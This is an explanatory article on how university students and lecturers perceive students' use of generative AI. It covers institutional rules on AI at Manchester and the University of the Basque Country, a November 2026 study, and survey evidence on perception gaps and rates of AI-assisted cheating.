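# How students and lecturers see AI use at university: the November 2026 study and the evidence around it

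## How is students' use of AI judged at universities?

Generative AI, or AI for short, is software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that produces text, code or images on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, university students have used AI to find and summarise reading, plan essays, correct their language and, in some cases, write whole assignments. Whether a particular use breaks the rules depends on the country, the university, the subject and often the individual assignment. Most of the people who apply these rules are lecturers, meaning anyone who teaches and marks at a university, whatever their local title.

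Academic misconduct means breaking a university's rules on assessed work, which includes presenting work as one's own when it is not. Universities wrote their procedures for older forms of misconduct, such as copied passages, bought essays and notes smuggled into exams, and AI use does not fit those cases well.

### What a marker can see

AI can now do ordinary coursework from start to finish. A student who pastes in an essay question gets a structured answer within minutes, and can then ask for a simpler style or a different argument. AI can also produce lab reports, analyse data and complete programming exercises. The University of Manchester's *Guidelines* on AI, last edited in April 2026, encourage using it in academic work to find and summarise the key publications in a field, analyse data and draw the charts, point out gaps in an argument, and generate first drafts of papers. These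 tasks make up almost all of a student's assignment.

A finished essay may not show how a student used AI. Three students could hand in equally good essays on the same question. One might have written it alone, another might have written a draft and had AI tidy the grammar, and the third might have had AI write it and then changed a few sentences. The lecturer would not have seen any of them work.

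Copied text is easier to deal with than AI-generated text because it has a source. An older edition of the University of Manchester's *Academic Malpractice Procedure*, which has no rules on AI, describes the marker's task. Turnitin, a program that compares submitted work with a database of other texts, flags the passages that match. The marker then obtains the original where possible, indicates what the student took from it, and writes a short statement of why this looks like malpractice (Manchester's word for misconduct). With AI there is usually no original to find, because the software composes new text each time. The marker has only an impression, perhaps that the prose is too smooth or unlike the student's earlier work.

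The University of the Basque Country's guidance page for students and staff, *Academic honesty in the use of AI*, calls human intuition unreliable for determining authorship and warns that AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, often flag human writing as AI-generated. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), a resource commissioned by Australia's higher education regulator, describes detecting AI use with certainty as "all but impossible".

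Markers know who did the work in a supervised assessment, such as an exam, an oral or another observed task. Supervision is separate from a ban on AI, though people often confuse the two. The University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education* divides the university's assessments into "secure" ones, which students do in person and under supervision, and "open" ones, which should help them learn to use AI responsibly. Supervision makes an assessment secure, whether or not students are allowed to use AI in it.

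### Who sets the rules

Spain's Law 3/2022 covers students at public universities and defines academic fraud as any premeditated behaviour that tends to falsify the result of an exam or assignment, one's own or someone else's, that a student needs in order to pass a subject or prove academic performance (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2022). Fraud in a final degree project, master's dissertation or doctoral thesis is a very serious offence, and the university can expel the student for between two months and three years. Fraud in other work is a serious offence, and the student can be expelled for up to a month or lose that semester's ordinary exam sitting in the subject.

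The law was published nine months before ChatGPT came out, and its disciplinary articles do not mention AI. Universities may define the offences in more detail but may not add new ones. So unless regional law provides another basis, a Spanish public university that wants to punish undeclared AI use has to treat it as one of the existing offences.

The UK government leaves AI policy to universities. When a member of parliament asked in March 2026 how generative AI was affecting academic standards, the education minister Josh MacAlister replied that universities are autonomous and responsible for designing their own AI policies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026). England's regulator, the Office for Students, similarly encourages universities and colleges to experiment while paying attention to the risks, in *Embracing innovation in higher education*. A common national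 rule looks unlikely. The QAA, the UK's quality body for higher education, reported in *The perfect storm* that sector-wide guidance is difficult to put into practice. The OIA, which reviews students' complaints in England and Wales, observed in its *Casework note* that there is less consensus about AI in assessment than about students' need for AI skills.

Australia is somewhere between the two. Its national standards require universities to ensure that students demonstrate the learning outcomes of their degree, and AI use can undermine that. Universities largely decide how to meet this requirement, and the advice from Lodge and colleagues is explicitly not prescriptive.

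Within a university the decision often travels further down. The University of Cambridge's *Generative AI and Assessment* directs students to the guidance of their own department or faculty and to the assignment itself. Manchester has gone further and made the choice compulsory. Under the University of Manchester's *AI in Teaching and Learning Policy approved* (2026), in force since 1 September 2026, academics must put every summative assessment, meaning every one that counts towards a mark, into one of four categories and tell students which one it is:

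- AI Prohibited.
- AI Minimal, for help with presentation and polishing.
- AI Permitted, for wider uses that the lecturer has to specify.
- AI-Integrated, where students cannot complete the task without AI. The university expects very few of these.

Academics in each discipline choose the category within the university's framework. *Preparing for the new AI in Teaching and Learning Policy* (Carrigan, 2026), which gives instructions for Manchester's Faculty of Humanities, assigns this choice to the unit lead, the academic in charge of a single course unit. A student taking six units may therefore meet several different but valid rules in one semester.

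Carrigan (2026), in *Building a working consensus on AI in teaching and learning*, gives two reasons for not setting one detailed rule for a whole university. Disciplines differ in what they are trying to teach, so such a rule would backfire. Staff also disagree about AI. Some want it kept out of the university altogether, some want the same but see no realistic way of doing it, and others think students must prepare for a future in which AI is everywhere. Students had been getting all these messages at once and working out for themselves what to do. Carrigan also criticises the common "traffic light" scheme of red, amber and green, because lecturers tend to mark nearly everything amber, which doesn't help students know what is allowed. Splitting amber into Minimal and Permitted makes lecturers choose between the two. Carrigan's rule of thumb for choosing is whether AI would change what the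 student is saying or only how the student says it.

That question is sensible for a lecturer writing an assignment brief, but it is much harder to answer about a submitted essay. Lodge and colleagues argue that, in most cases, allowing any AI use in effect permits its use for the entire task, since nobody can see where the student stopped. The same reasoning applies to a ban on AI in unsupervised work. Manchester's categories give honest students useful guidance, which is what Carrigan wants from them, but a marker cannot use them to check whether a student followed it.

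A malpractice case usually starts with a marker's suspicion, but other people decide whether to punish the student. Under the older edition of the University of Manchester's malpractice procedure, the marker sends the evidence to an officer in the school, who decides whether the problem is poor practice, such as sloppy citation, or potential malpractice. Only a disciplinary panel can impose a penalty. If the marker suspects that someone else wrote the work but there is no direct evidence, two academics can question the student in an oral examination, normally for no more than half an hour. According to its summary page, the current *Academic Malpractice Procedure* also covers when AI use may count as malpractice.

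### The Basque rules and Manchester's

The University of the Basque Country (EHU) is a useful example because it has published its reasoning in some detail. Researchers from EHU and Manchester also did the research reported in pressetext's *Studenten nutzen KI nur selten zum Betrügen*, a November 2026 news agency report on lecturers who overestimate how intensively their students use AI.

The University of the Basque Country (EHU) distinguishes plagiarism from fraud. Its protocol on academic ethics defines plagiarism as copying other people's ideas or texts without citing them and presenting them as one's own. AI software does not normally copy a particular work, so the university concludes that "using AI is not plagiarism". However, concealing the use of AI, or handing authorship over to it, may be fraud. For example, a student who has AI write two pages of an essay and submits them without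 saying so has claimed authorship of something they did not write.

The principles that EHU (2025) adopted for the whole university require students to declare their use of AI, which means stating how it contributed to a piece of assessed work. EHU asks for the name, version and date of the tool and what it was used for, and distinguishes three kinds of use. Students cite AI-generated text that appears in the work much like any other source, and give the prompt (the instruction typed into the software) in the text, in an appendix or through a link. They mark passages translated by AI as machine translations. If they used AI as an adviser, for example on style, spelling, data analysis or literature searches, they describe the exchange in the relevant part of the work.

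Students still may not present AI output as their own, include it without declaring it, or use AI in an exam or continuous assessment where the instructions forbid it. Faculties and departments can adapt the general rules, and the course guide has to state what the lecturer allows. EHU considers a general ban pointless, partly because nobody could detect violations. It also thinks that grading only the final document no longer makes sense, and wants the process of doing the work and in-person written and oral tests to count for more.

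EHU's texts differ slightly on whether a full declaration always clears the student. Under the 2025 principles, relying on AI could be fraud unless the student explicitly mentions it. According to the guidance page, delegating authorship may be fraud in itself. Under the model clause that EHU offers for course guides, unrevised AI content is also an infringement, and AI should never replace the student's own intellectual work. The safest reading is probably that a declaration removes the deceit but does not make the AI's work the student's own.

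The University of Manchester treats submitting AI's work as one's own as plagiarism. It tells staff and students to treat AI output as they would another person's work, so failing to acknowledge it is the same offence as copying from a classmate. It also asks students to declare any use of AI in preparing assessed work and to explain its role, though it admits that AI features in everyday software can make it unclear what needs declaring. Students may use AI to correct grammar and spelling if the substance stays the same and the assessment allows it. The university does not accept the output of AI detectors as evidence of malpractice.

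For the student with the two undeclared pages the label may seem academic, since both universities can punish it. It matters more at the edges. Spanish law makes premeditation part of the definition of fraud, whereas Manchester's older procedure covers malpractice "intentional or otherwise", so a student who honestly misunderstood the AI rules has a better defence in Bilbao than in Manchester. The label can also affect the penalty in Spain. One natural reading of the Boletín Oficial del Estado is that plagiarising a work is always a very serious offence, while fraud in ordinary coursework is only a serious one. (The sentence is ambiguous, and plagiarism may reach the higher level only in a degree project or thesis.)

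### Four different disagreements

The rules are so local and the evidence so thin that students and lecturers can easily see AI use differently. Their views may differ on at least four questions: how much students use AI, what they use it for, which uses are acceptable, and how AI affects learning.

How much students use AI and what they use it for are questions of fact. Students know the answers for themselves, though they may have reasons not to admit them, while lecturers mostly have to guess. A perception gap is the difference between what one group believes about another group's AI use and what that other group reports, and it can arise on either question. For example, a lecturer may be right that nearly everyone in the class uses AI every week but wrong to suppose that they use it for delegation (handing over all or part of the task), when most of them are asking for feedback or an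 explanation of the reading.

Judging whether a use of AI is acceptable is different from establishing what a student did. A lecturer and a student can disagree about whether an AI summary of an article is cheating or ordinary study without either being mistaken about what happened. A written rule can settle what the student may do on that assignment, but it will not necessarily change what either of them thinks is fair. Carrigan separates the two questions for unit leads at Manchester, asking them to consider first how they believe students have used AI on an assessment and how reliable the signals behind that belief are, and then which of those uses they are comfortable with.

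How AI affects learning is also a factual question, but asking students and lecturers for their views can't settle it. Students may be wrong to feel that AI helps them understand a subject, and lecturers may be wrong to fear that it doesn't. Answering the question requires measuring what students can do without help after they have used AI.

Students and lecturers can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. They could give the same estimate of how many students use AI but disagree about whether students should use it, or they could agree on every rule while lecturers overestimate how many students break it. *Still emerging* (Song, 2026), a survey of staff and students at a single institution, found that students were more positive than staff about the gains from AI. This finding is closest to the question about learning, although "gains" could equally mean saved time, and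 it does not show whether staff knew how much their students used AI. Song also found that staff varied in their own use of AI and in their expertise, enough that many would have had difficulty recognising educationally appropriate uses or telling how far students were keeping to them.

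## What did the November 2026 study find?

Many lecturers believe that their students use AI much more intensively than the students actually do, according to researchers at the University of Manchester and EHU. pressetext reported this on 6 November 2026 under a headline that students rarely use AI to cheat and a subheading that lecturers' suspicions are often exaggerated. The free part of the article gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the gap is or whether it varies between uses of AI. It also omits the names of the researchers and the journal, how many students and lecturers took part, where and when the researchers recruited them, and what they asked each group.

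Five days later, the technology site TechRadar published *'We need to move beyond a climate of suspicion'* (Cawley, 2026), which covered a new study that had found "major gaps" in how students and lecturers see AI. This is probably the same study, since the subject and timing fit, but the headline doesn't include the names of the universities or the person quoted.

Each university has produced other research on AI that is easy to confuse with this study. Song's survey, published in August 2026, came from Manchester. The main use of AI that its students consistently reported was improving their language and producing text. The University of the Basque Country's *A study disproves claim that AI use directly triggers plagiarism* (2025) announced work by the university's researchers, who thought that promoting academic integrity and student motivation would do more good than banning AI. There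 is no evidence that either project supplied the data for the November study.

The main finding is plausible. In a 2024 survey by the education company Coursera, UK academics believed that students used AI for 43% of their university work, while students put the figure at 24% (*Students ‘not using AI as much as academics think’*, Times Higher Education, 2024). But the November finding is hard to interpret without the survey questions, because "intensively" could mean how often students use AI or how much of their work they hand over to it. Lecturers could also overestimate how often students use AI and still be right about how many cheat.

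The headline about cheating therefore needs its own evidence. A photo caption in the pressetext article describes AI as often used only as a legitimate aid, which is a weaker claim than the headline. A student who used AI properly on nine assignments but had it write the tenth would have used it mostly legitimately and still committed misconduct.

Even if "many lecturers" overestimate AI use, the average guess may still be accurate. Suppose that half the students in a department use AI every week, half the lecturers guess 30%, and the other half guess 70%. Half the lecturers would be overestimating AI use, but the average guess would be exactly right. To show that lecturers as a group tend to overestimate, the study would have to report the average guess or, better, the full spread of guesses.

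The comparison also depends on which students the lecturers had in mind. A chemistry lecturer in Bilbao could be right about her own students even if her guess is too high for history students in Manchester. The fairest comparison would ask lecturers about the students they teach and then ask those same students. If what students "really do" comes from their own answers, as it would in an ordinary survey, some of the gap may be under-reporting, where people say they do something less than they actually do, often because others disapprove of it.

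If the gap is real, it would make sense to tell lecturers about it, since many of them would be mistaken about their students. The call to move beyond a "climate of suspicion" goes further, because a lecturer's estimate of AI use across a class, accurate or not, doesn't establish whether she is right about a particular essay she reports.

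## Do lecturers overestimate how much students use AI?

Before November 2026, studies comparing lecturers' beliefs with students' answers usually found that lecturers overestimated students' AI use. There are exceptions, and in one survey of UK universities a large gap had nearly disappeared a year later.

### Measuring the gap

A simple subtraction gives the size of the perception gap:

gap = average of lecturers' predictions − average of students' self-reports

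A self-report is a person's answer to a survey question about what they themselves do. The gap is positive when lecturers overestimate students' AI use and negative when they underestimate it.

In the 2024 Coursera survey, UK academics estimated student AI use at 43%, while students reported 24%, a gap of 19 percentage points. The polling company Censuswide questioned 1,000 students aged 18 to 24 and 501 educators between 4 and 14 October 2024, according to FE News' *Students are using AI significantly less in their studies than educators think*.

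In the study, 21% of the students said they didn't use AI at all. If the average of 24% includes them, the students who did use AI used it for about 30% of their work (24 ÷ 0.79). If lecturers had only those AI users in mind, their estimate would have been 13 points too high instead of 19.

The subtraction is only valid if both groups understood the question the same way. A student who asks AI to explain one difficult article and then writes the essay alone may not count that essay as work done with AI, but a lecturer might.

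### A German study that paid for good guesses

Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, made a more careful comparison. They asked teachers and students at German universities about the same six tasks: searching for information, searching the literature, writing, coding, translating and making visualisations. The final samples came to 236 people. (The abstract has 113 teachers and 123 students, and the methods section has these numbers the other way round.)

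For each task, everyone rated how often they used AI, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They also rated delegation, meaning how much of the result was AI's work rather than their own, on a slider from 0 to 100. Someone who always uses AI when writing, but only to check the commas, would score 5 for frequency and close to zero for delegation. Each group then predicted the other group's answers on the same scales.

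Teachers and students were rewarded for accurate predictions. Teachers could add €5 to a charity donation if their average prediction of frequency matched the students' average. For predictions about delegation, they could add €5 for coming within five points and €9 for an exact match. The corresponding rewards for students were €1, €1 and €9, which they kept for themselves.

A reward matters because without one, a lecturer who is fed up with AI can write down a very high number in protest. The money depended on matching what students reported, not what they really did, so a lecturer who thought students played down their AI use should have guessed below what they believed the real figure to be. This makes it harder to argue that the lecturers were simply correcting for students' under-reporting. However, the sums were small, and a good guess about a single task earned nothing by itself because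 the reward depended on the average across tasks.

Students did use AI more than teachers, by 0.35 points on the five-point frequency scale (d = 0.36, a small effect) and by 15.72 points on the delegation scale (d = 0.66, a medium effect). The standardised effect size d is the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers. The gap between students and teachers was largest for information searches. Translation was the only task for which teachers used AI more often.

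Lecturers and students each expected the other group to use AI more than it reported doing. Lecturers predicted that students would use AI very often and delegate a lot to it. Students predicted that lecturers would use AI about as much as students did, which was too high. Albers and colleagues attribute the students' mistake to the false-consensus effect, in which people wrongly assume that others behave as they do.

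The predictions missed by an average of 1.02 points for frequency (d = 1.75) and 25.89 points for delegation (d = 2.08). The paper presents these figures as the amount by which each group overestimated the other, but they are absolute errors, which count low guesses the same as high ones. If the true figure is 40 and two lecturers guess 20 and 60, their average guess is correct, but their average absolute error is 20. Any group of imperfect guessers has an average absolute error above zero, so the very large effect sizes don't show that anyone overestimated. Comparing the average predictions with the self-reports shows whether the guesses were too high or too low overall.

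The lecturers probably did overestimate students' AI use, but the paper's headline numbers are not a good measure of the size of the overestimate. If the lecturers' guesses had formed a bell curve around the true figure, an average miss of 1.02 points would imply a standard deviation of about 1.3. People's answers about their own use had a standard deviation of only about 1.1. The lecturers' guesses at an average would therefore have had to vary more than the behaviour of individual people, which is hard to believe. The same calculation for delegation gives about 32 points against 29.

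Albers and colleagues expected teachers to predict better than students because teachers observe many students over many years, but the teachers did no better. Students were slightly more accurate about frequency (d = 0.16), but this difference disappeared with another sample of students, and there was no significant difference for delegation. Years of marking may not help much if finished work doesn't show how students produced it.

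The samples are the study's main weakness. Of the 1,091 teachers who started the survey, only about one in nine ended up in the analysis, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to finish. Recruiting through universities brought in only 47 students, so the main analysis uses students from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These students may be keener on technology than most. If so, their answers would be higher than ordinary students', and the true gap would be larger than the study found.

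American researchers have found overestimates too. DeStefano, Hackney and Moskal (2026), in *Understanding the Generative AI Divide*, describe a study by Saeli and colleagues in which instructors overestimated students on 84% of the matching survey questions. The largest gap was in overall frequency of use, where students averaged 1.83 on a six-point scale and instructors guessed 3.19. The instructors also overestimated how much students trusted AI feedback and how much they preferred AI to tutors and classmates. Slepchuk and John also found an overestimate in a study of marketing courses. DeStefano and colleagues write that faculty "consistently" overestimate students' AI use, but two studies are limited evidence for that claim.

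### Were the lecturers of 2024 wrong or early?

Coursera commissioned another survey in October 2025. UK students said they used AI for 48% of their studies, and lecturers guessed 46%, according to FE News' *Higher education divide widens* (2025). Lecturers had gone from overestimating students' use by 19 points to underestimating it by 2.

| UK universities | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
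| Share of study done with AI, students' answer | 24% | 48% |
| Share of study done with AI, lecturers' guess | 43% | 46% |
| Gap, in percentage points | +19 | −2 |
| Students who use AI for research | 56% | 42% |
| Students who use AI to write essays and other content | 39% | 45% |
| Students who use AI for exam revision | 43% | 44% |
| Students whose grades improved a lot with AI | 8% | 43% |
| Lecturers who say their university has an AI policy | 48% | 30% |

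Nearly all of this change came from the students, whose answer rose by 24 points while the lecturers' guess rose by three. A lecturer who still believed the 2024 figure of 43% in October 2025 would have underestimated students' AI use.

If both surveys are right, lecturers in 2024 overestimated how much students used AI. Coursera asked them about use at the time, so the later rise doesn't make their estimate correct. Still, a university that planned its assessments around that estimate would have been better prepared for 2025 than one that relied on the students' answers. Students may also have been using AI more in 2024 than they admitted, and become more open about it a year later.

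There are good reasons to doubt that the two surveys are comparable. The 2024 survey covered students aged 18 to 24, while the 2025 one covered all students aged 18 and over, as FE News' *New Coursera report* (2025) explains. The lower rows of the table are also odd. The share of study done with AI doubled, yet fewer students used AI for research and hardly any more used it for revision. Students might have been using AI more heavily for the same purposes. But the proportion whose grades had improved a lot rose from 8% to 43%, and far fewer lecturers said that their university had an AI policy, although universities are unlikely to have been scrapping their policies. Changes this large suggest that the people or the questions differed between the two years. AI use surely rose, but perhaps by less than the surveys indicate.

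Other surveys report very different levels of use. In spring 2025, DeStefano and colleagues found that only about a quarter of 3,164 students at the University of Central Florida were using AI for academic work. That autumn, Coursera's *AI in Higher Education* (2026) put the figure at 97% among students in five countries. Whether a lecturer who guesses 60% is overestimating student use therefore depends on which survey the guess is compared with.

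Students also vary a lot in how much they use AI, so a lecturer who guessed the average exactly could still be badly wrong about many of them. In the five countries together, 13% of students used AI for up to a quarter of their tasks, 50% for between a quarter and a half, 26% for between a half and three quarters, and 11% for more than that.

Coursera has a commercial interest in how universities respond to AI. It has more than 210 university partners and 770 customers for its campus service, according to its announcement of the results. It sells universities courses on generative AI, software for building courses with AI, and tools for preventing cheating. In 2024 Marni Baker Stein, the company's chief content officer, warned that lecturers' overestimates could lead to restrictive policies and recommended AI literacy programmes. In 2025, with the gap gone, she recommended AI training across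 whole institutions. Coursera could profit from both recommendations. This doesn't make the figures false, and Censuswide is a member of the British Polling Council. Coursera also deserves credit for publishing a result that didn't support its own earlier headline. But independent researchers would probably have asked more precisely what doing a task "with AI" means.

### Small gaps and underestimates

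Students' guesses about each other are a useful comparison, because students see more of how other students work than lecturers do. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students at an elite American college believed, on average, that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. The true figure was 61.6%, but that includes students who used AI only occasionally, so counting only regular users would widen the gap.

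*A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion but has the same difficulty. It reports that computing students underestimated how many of their peers used AI for homework. About 75% used it at least occasionally, but only half thought that three quarters or more of their peers did. However, only 32% reported moderate or very frequent use, and 85% thought that at least half of their peers used AI. If "using AI" means using it often, most of these students overestimated how many of their peers did.

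The Hechinger Report describes a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago in which 60% said they used AI and 90% believed that the average student did. This gap is much larger, but it doesn't show that students overestimate AI use, because the 90% weren't estimating how many students use it. If 60% of students use AI, the average student does, and the 90% are right.

In *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI*, Denkin (2024) surveyed teachers in one department at Uppsala University in Sweden and found that their views matched the university's records of cheating investigations from 2004 to 2023. Both indicated that cheating was not very common but was increasing. This is only weak evidence that lecturers judge AI use well, because it concerns the trend in cheating, not how much students use AI. The records also partly reflect what teachers already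 believed, since an investigation usually starts with a teacher's report.

Outside universities, however, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people in the United States underestimated how many others use AI chatbots to write messages, guessing 42.4% on average. They also thought their own friends, relatives and close colleagues were less likely to do this than the general public. Lecturers might similarly give a lower figure for students they know well than for "students" in general.

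### Why would lecturers guess too high?

Baker Stein's explanation in 2024 was that academics used AI a great deal themselves and assumed that students did too. Times Higher Education reported that 48% of academics in that survey often used AI and another 21% used it all the time.

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* gives some support for this idea. People who used AI more for their own messages also thought that more people did so, with correlations of at least 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 is weak, accounting for only 4% of the variation in people's guesses. The influence could also run the other way, if people start using AI because they think everyone else does.

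The evidence on lecturers mostly goes against the idea that they judge students' AI use by their own. In the German study, teachers used AI less than students on most tasks, so teachers who judged students by themselves should have guessed too low. Between the two Coursera surveys, the proportion of UK lecturers who used AI all the time rose from 21% to 33%, but their guess about students' use hardly changed.

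For *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, Angehr, Bloem and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 3,000 American faculty in the summer of 2025. They found that 74% believed their students used AI to write essays or papers, and 46% thought at least half did. English and history faculty were among the most likely to believe students wrote essays with AI, but were often among the least likely to use AI in their own work. Similarly, faculty at colleges with open admission used AI slightly more than those at the most selective colleges, but were less likely to report most kinds of student use.

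Lecturers' beliefs about how much students use AI seem to depend more on what they teach than on whether they use AI themselves. The proportion who believed that students solved homework problems with AI ranged from 28% to 86% depending on the discipline. Angehr and colleagues link these differences to the assignments that lecturers set. Lecturers may be generalising from the work they see, or they may be judging their own classes accurately. The survey didn't include students, so it can't show which.

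Memorable cases are another possible cause. A lecturer who spends an afternoon checking an essay full of invented references will remember it longer than the forty honest essays in the same pile. The Chicago researchers suggest something similar about students, who hear others talking about ChatGPT and see it open on other people's laptops. News coverage could have the same effect on lecturers who have never handled a case themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the surveys of lecturers described here tested neither. Researchers could test the effect of news coverage by showing half of a group of lecturers stories about AI cheating, then asking the whole group to estimate their students' AI use.

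Many lecturers may also simply not know how much students use AI. People who don't know a percentage often guess near the middle, and UK lecturers guessed 43% one year and 46% the next while the figure students reported doubled. The instructors in the study by Saeli and colleagues averaged 3.19 on a six-point scale, also close to the middle. Such guesses are too high when students use AI only a little and too low once they use it a lot. This explanation fits the German teachers less well, since they predicted very frequent use. It also doesn't easily fit the November 2026 study, if its data are recent, because many lecturers were still overestimating after students' use had grown. To separate ignorance from suspicion, researchers could ask lecturers what share of students have tried AI at least once, since nearly all have. Lecturers who were merely unsure would guess too low, while suspicious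 ones would not.

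## How often do students break the rules, and can their answers be trusted?

Every perception gap is measured using students' own answers, so any error in those answers directly affects the gap. The answers vary considerably between surveys, even on whether students use AI at all.

### How many students use AI?

In the UK, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) covers 1,054 full-time undergraduates, polled in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,027 home students, and no international ones, between 13 June and 13 July 2025 (Times Higher Education, *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, 2025). Stephen Gow, Sam Illingworth and two colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University polled more than 6,000 students at seven universities (Times Higher Education, *Majority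 of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, 2026). *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 1,484 undergraduates in their second year or above.

In the largest study, Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues analysed answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. They discussed the results in an interview with Kapoor, who writes for Berkeley. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 2,121 students, faculty and administrative staff.

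| Survey | When | What counted as use | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Armstrong | December 2025 | AI for any purpose this academic year | 95% |
| Stephenson and Armstrong | December 2025 | Generative AI to prepare assessed work, ever | 94% |
| *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* | Published 2026 | At least one AI service | 83% |
| Newton | August 2024 | At least one AI tool from a list, in the last 12 months | 81% |
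| YouGov | June–July 2025 | AI for any purpose | 74% |
| YouGov | June–July 2025 | AI for work and study towards the degree | 66% |
| Edinburgh Napier, from Times Higher Education | 2025 | AI for their studies | 68% |
| Chirikov and colleagues, from Kapoor | Spring 2024 | Generative AI | About two thirds |

HEPI's 95% figure uses a broad definition of AI use. The question included AI used for jobs and hobbies, and its examples included Grammarly, Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions, so a student who had turned on captions once could count as an AI user. Only 56% said they had used AI to generate text, down from 64% a year earlier.

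This doesn't explain the 94%, because that question was about assessed work and defined generative AI as tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The format of the question probably matters here. Students saw a list of specific uses, among them explaining concepts and searching the internet, and ticked any they had ever tried. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to explain a formula might tell YouGov that they don't use AI for their degree and still tick HEPI's box. (Kortext, the company that sponsors HEPI's survey, appears in it as an example of an AI study tool, so it has some interest in a high figure.)

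Far fewer students use AI every week than use it at all. In *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education*, 83% of students used at least one AI service, but only 44% used AI every week. Among administrative staff, 85% used AI, the highest share of any group, but only 16% used it every week, the lowest share. YouGov found that 66% of students used AI for degree work and 33% did so at least weekly.

International students use AI more than home students, so leaving them out lowers the total slightly. In a YouGov survey commissioned by Studiosity (2025), a company that sells study support, 88% of international students and 60% of home students had used AI for study tasks. The overall figure was 64%, which implies that about one respondent in seven was international. Including them raised the total by four points, much less than the gap of nearly thirty points between the YouGov and HEPI figures.

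The dates don't explain the differences either. Use has grown, but Newton's 81% is from ten months before YouGov's 66%. Newton recruited students through Prolific, as Albers and colleagues did in Germany, and this may have raised the figure. The Edinburgh Napier sample may have lowered its figure. Gow and Illingworth (2026), in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…*, stress how many "conscientious objectors" they found, and students who object to AI on principle may have been especially willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

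### How many break the rules?

In HEPI's latest survey, 12% of students said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8% in the previous survey and 3% in the one before. Students could also tick a separate option for editing AI-generated text before including it, and 25% did. The question asked whether students had ever done these things, and ChatGPT was just over a year old at the first survey and three years old by the latest. Some of the increase would therefore have happened even if students were no more likely to do this in any given year.

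HEPI's 12% includes some students who had permission to use AI, so it isn't a cheating rate. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that universities increasingly encourage or require AI in assessments. The 12% would also leave out a student who was told not to use AI but had it plan the whole essay.

YouGov asked about work that counted towards a pass or fail grade:

- 3% of all students had AI create an entire piece and submitted it without editing.
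- 8% had AI create an entire piece and edited it first.
- 13% had AI create sections of a piece.

In total, 15% of all students did at least one of these, or 23% of those who use AI for their degree. For each of the three, between 41% and 58% of the students who had done it considered it unacceptable. So at least some students will admit in a survey to something they believe is wrong.

The Edinburgh Napier team asked more directly about breaking the rules. Of the students who used AI in their degree, 67% said they wouldn't use it for any part of an assessment if told not to, while 5.2% of habitual users admitted using it when told not to most of the time or always. If both percentages refer to the same students, about 28% gave some other answer, presumably that they do it rarely or sometimes. Most students say they would follow the rule, but the 28% matter more to a lecturer than the 5.2%.

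The team's figures also changed between April and July 2026. In the April preview, based on more than 7,000 responses, Gow and Illingworth reported that more than 10% of students used AI for all or most assessments even when told not to, and that another 20% sometimes did. The July figure for the first group is about half the April one. Removing poor-quality responses might explain some of the fall. But if the samples were 7,000 and 6,000, and we count only AI users, the number of habitual rule-breakers fell from about 490 to about 210. More than a quarter of the 1,000 missing responses would have had to come from habitual rule-breakers. It seems more likely that the researchers changed how they grouped the answers or which students they counted.

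Several readers of the July article didn't believe the students. One asked whether anything verified the answers, and another called the majority of students liars. But a third reader, who evidently marks students' work, said the results matched their experience. Most of the inappropriate use this reader had seen was in assignments that permitted AI, where students had paraphrased its output much as they used to paraphrase websites.

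Rates can be much higher in a single course. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot study, anonymously surveyed 120 students in a large computing class, and more than a quarter admitted to AI plagiarism. The study looked at students who paste the assignment into a chatbot and copy out the answer. That is a clearer offence than most and is easy to commit in programming, but we can't infer much about other courses from 120 students in one class.

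In Chirikov's American data, at least 9% of AI users had used AI to cheat, which is about 6% of all students. Cheating was more common outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Among daily users, 26% said they had used AI to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. Chirikov called these numbers conservative because students could report cheating only if they recognised that they had broken the rules, and because the data came from so early in the adoption of AI that the survey already felt like something "from a past life".

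Overall, between roughly one in twenty and one in four students admit to something a lecturer might call cheating. Most of that range comes from differences in what students were asked. Those who copied AI's text, those who ignored an instruction and those who think they cheated are overlapping but different groups.

### Does using ChatGPT lead to plagiarism?

In Chirikov's data, frequent AI users cheat more. Galindo-Domínguez, Campo, Delgado and Sainz de la Maza (2025) found a similar pattern among 507 students at the University of the Basque Country (EHU), where those who used ChatGPT more often for academic purposes also plagiarised more. An obvious explanation is that the more students use AI, the more they are tempted to let it do the work. But the university's press release on the 2025 study said that causality between ChatGPT use and plagiarism was "virtually non-existent", and its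 headline said the study disproved the claim that AI use directly triggers plagiarism.

The researchers also considered students' academic achievement, workload, competitiveness, lack of motivation, immersion in a "culture of cheating" (having friends who plagiarise, for example) and ignorance of the consequences. Lack of motivation and the culture of cheating were much more strongly related to plagiarism than ChatGPT use was. Together, these two factors and frequency of ChatGPT use accounted for almost 30% of the variation in dishonest behaviour.

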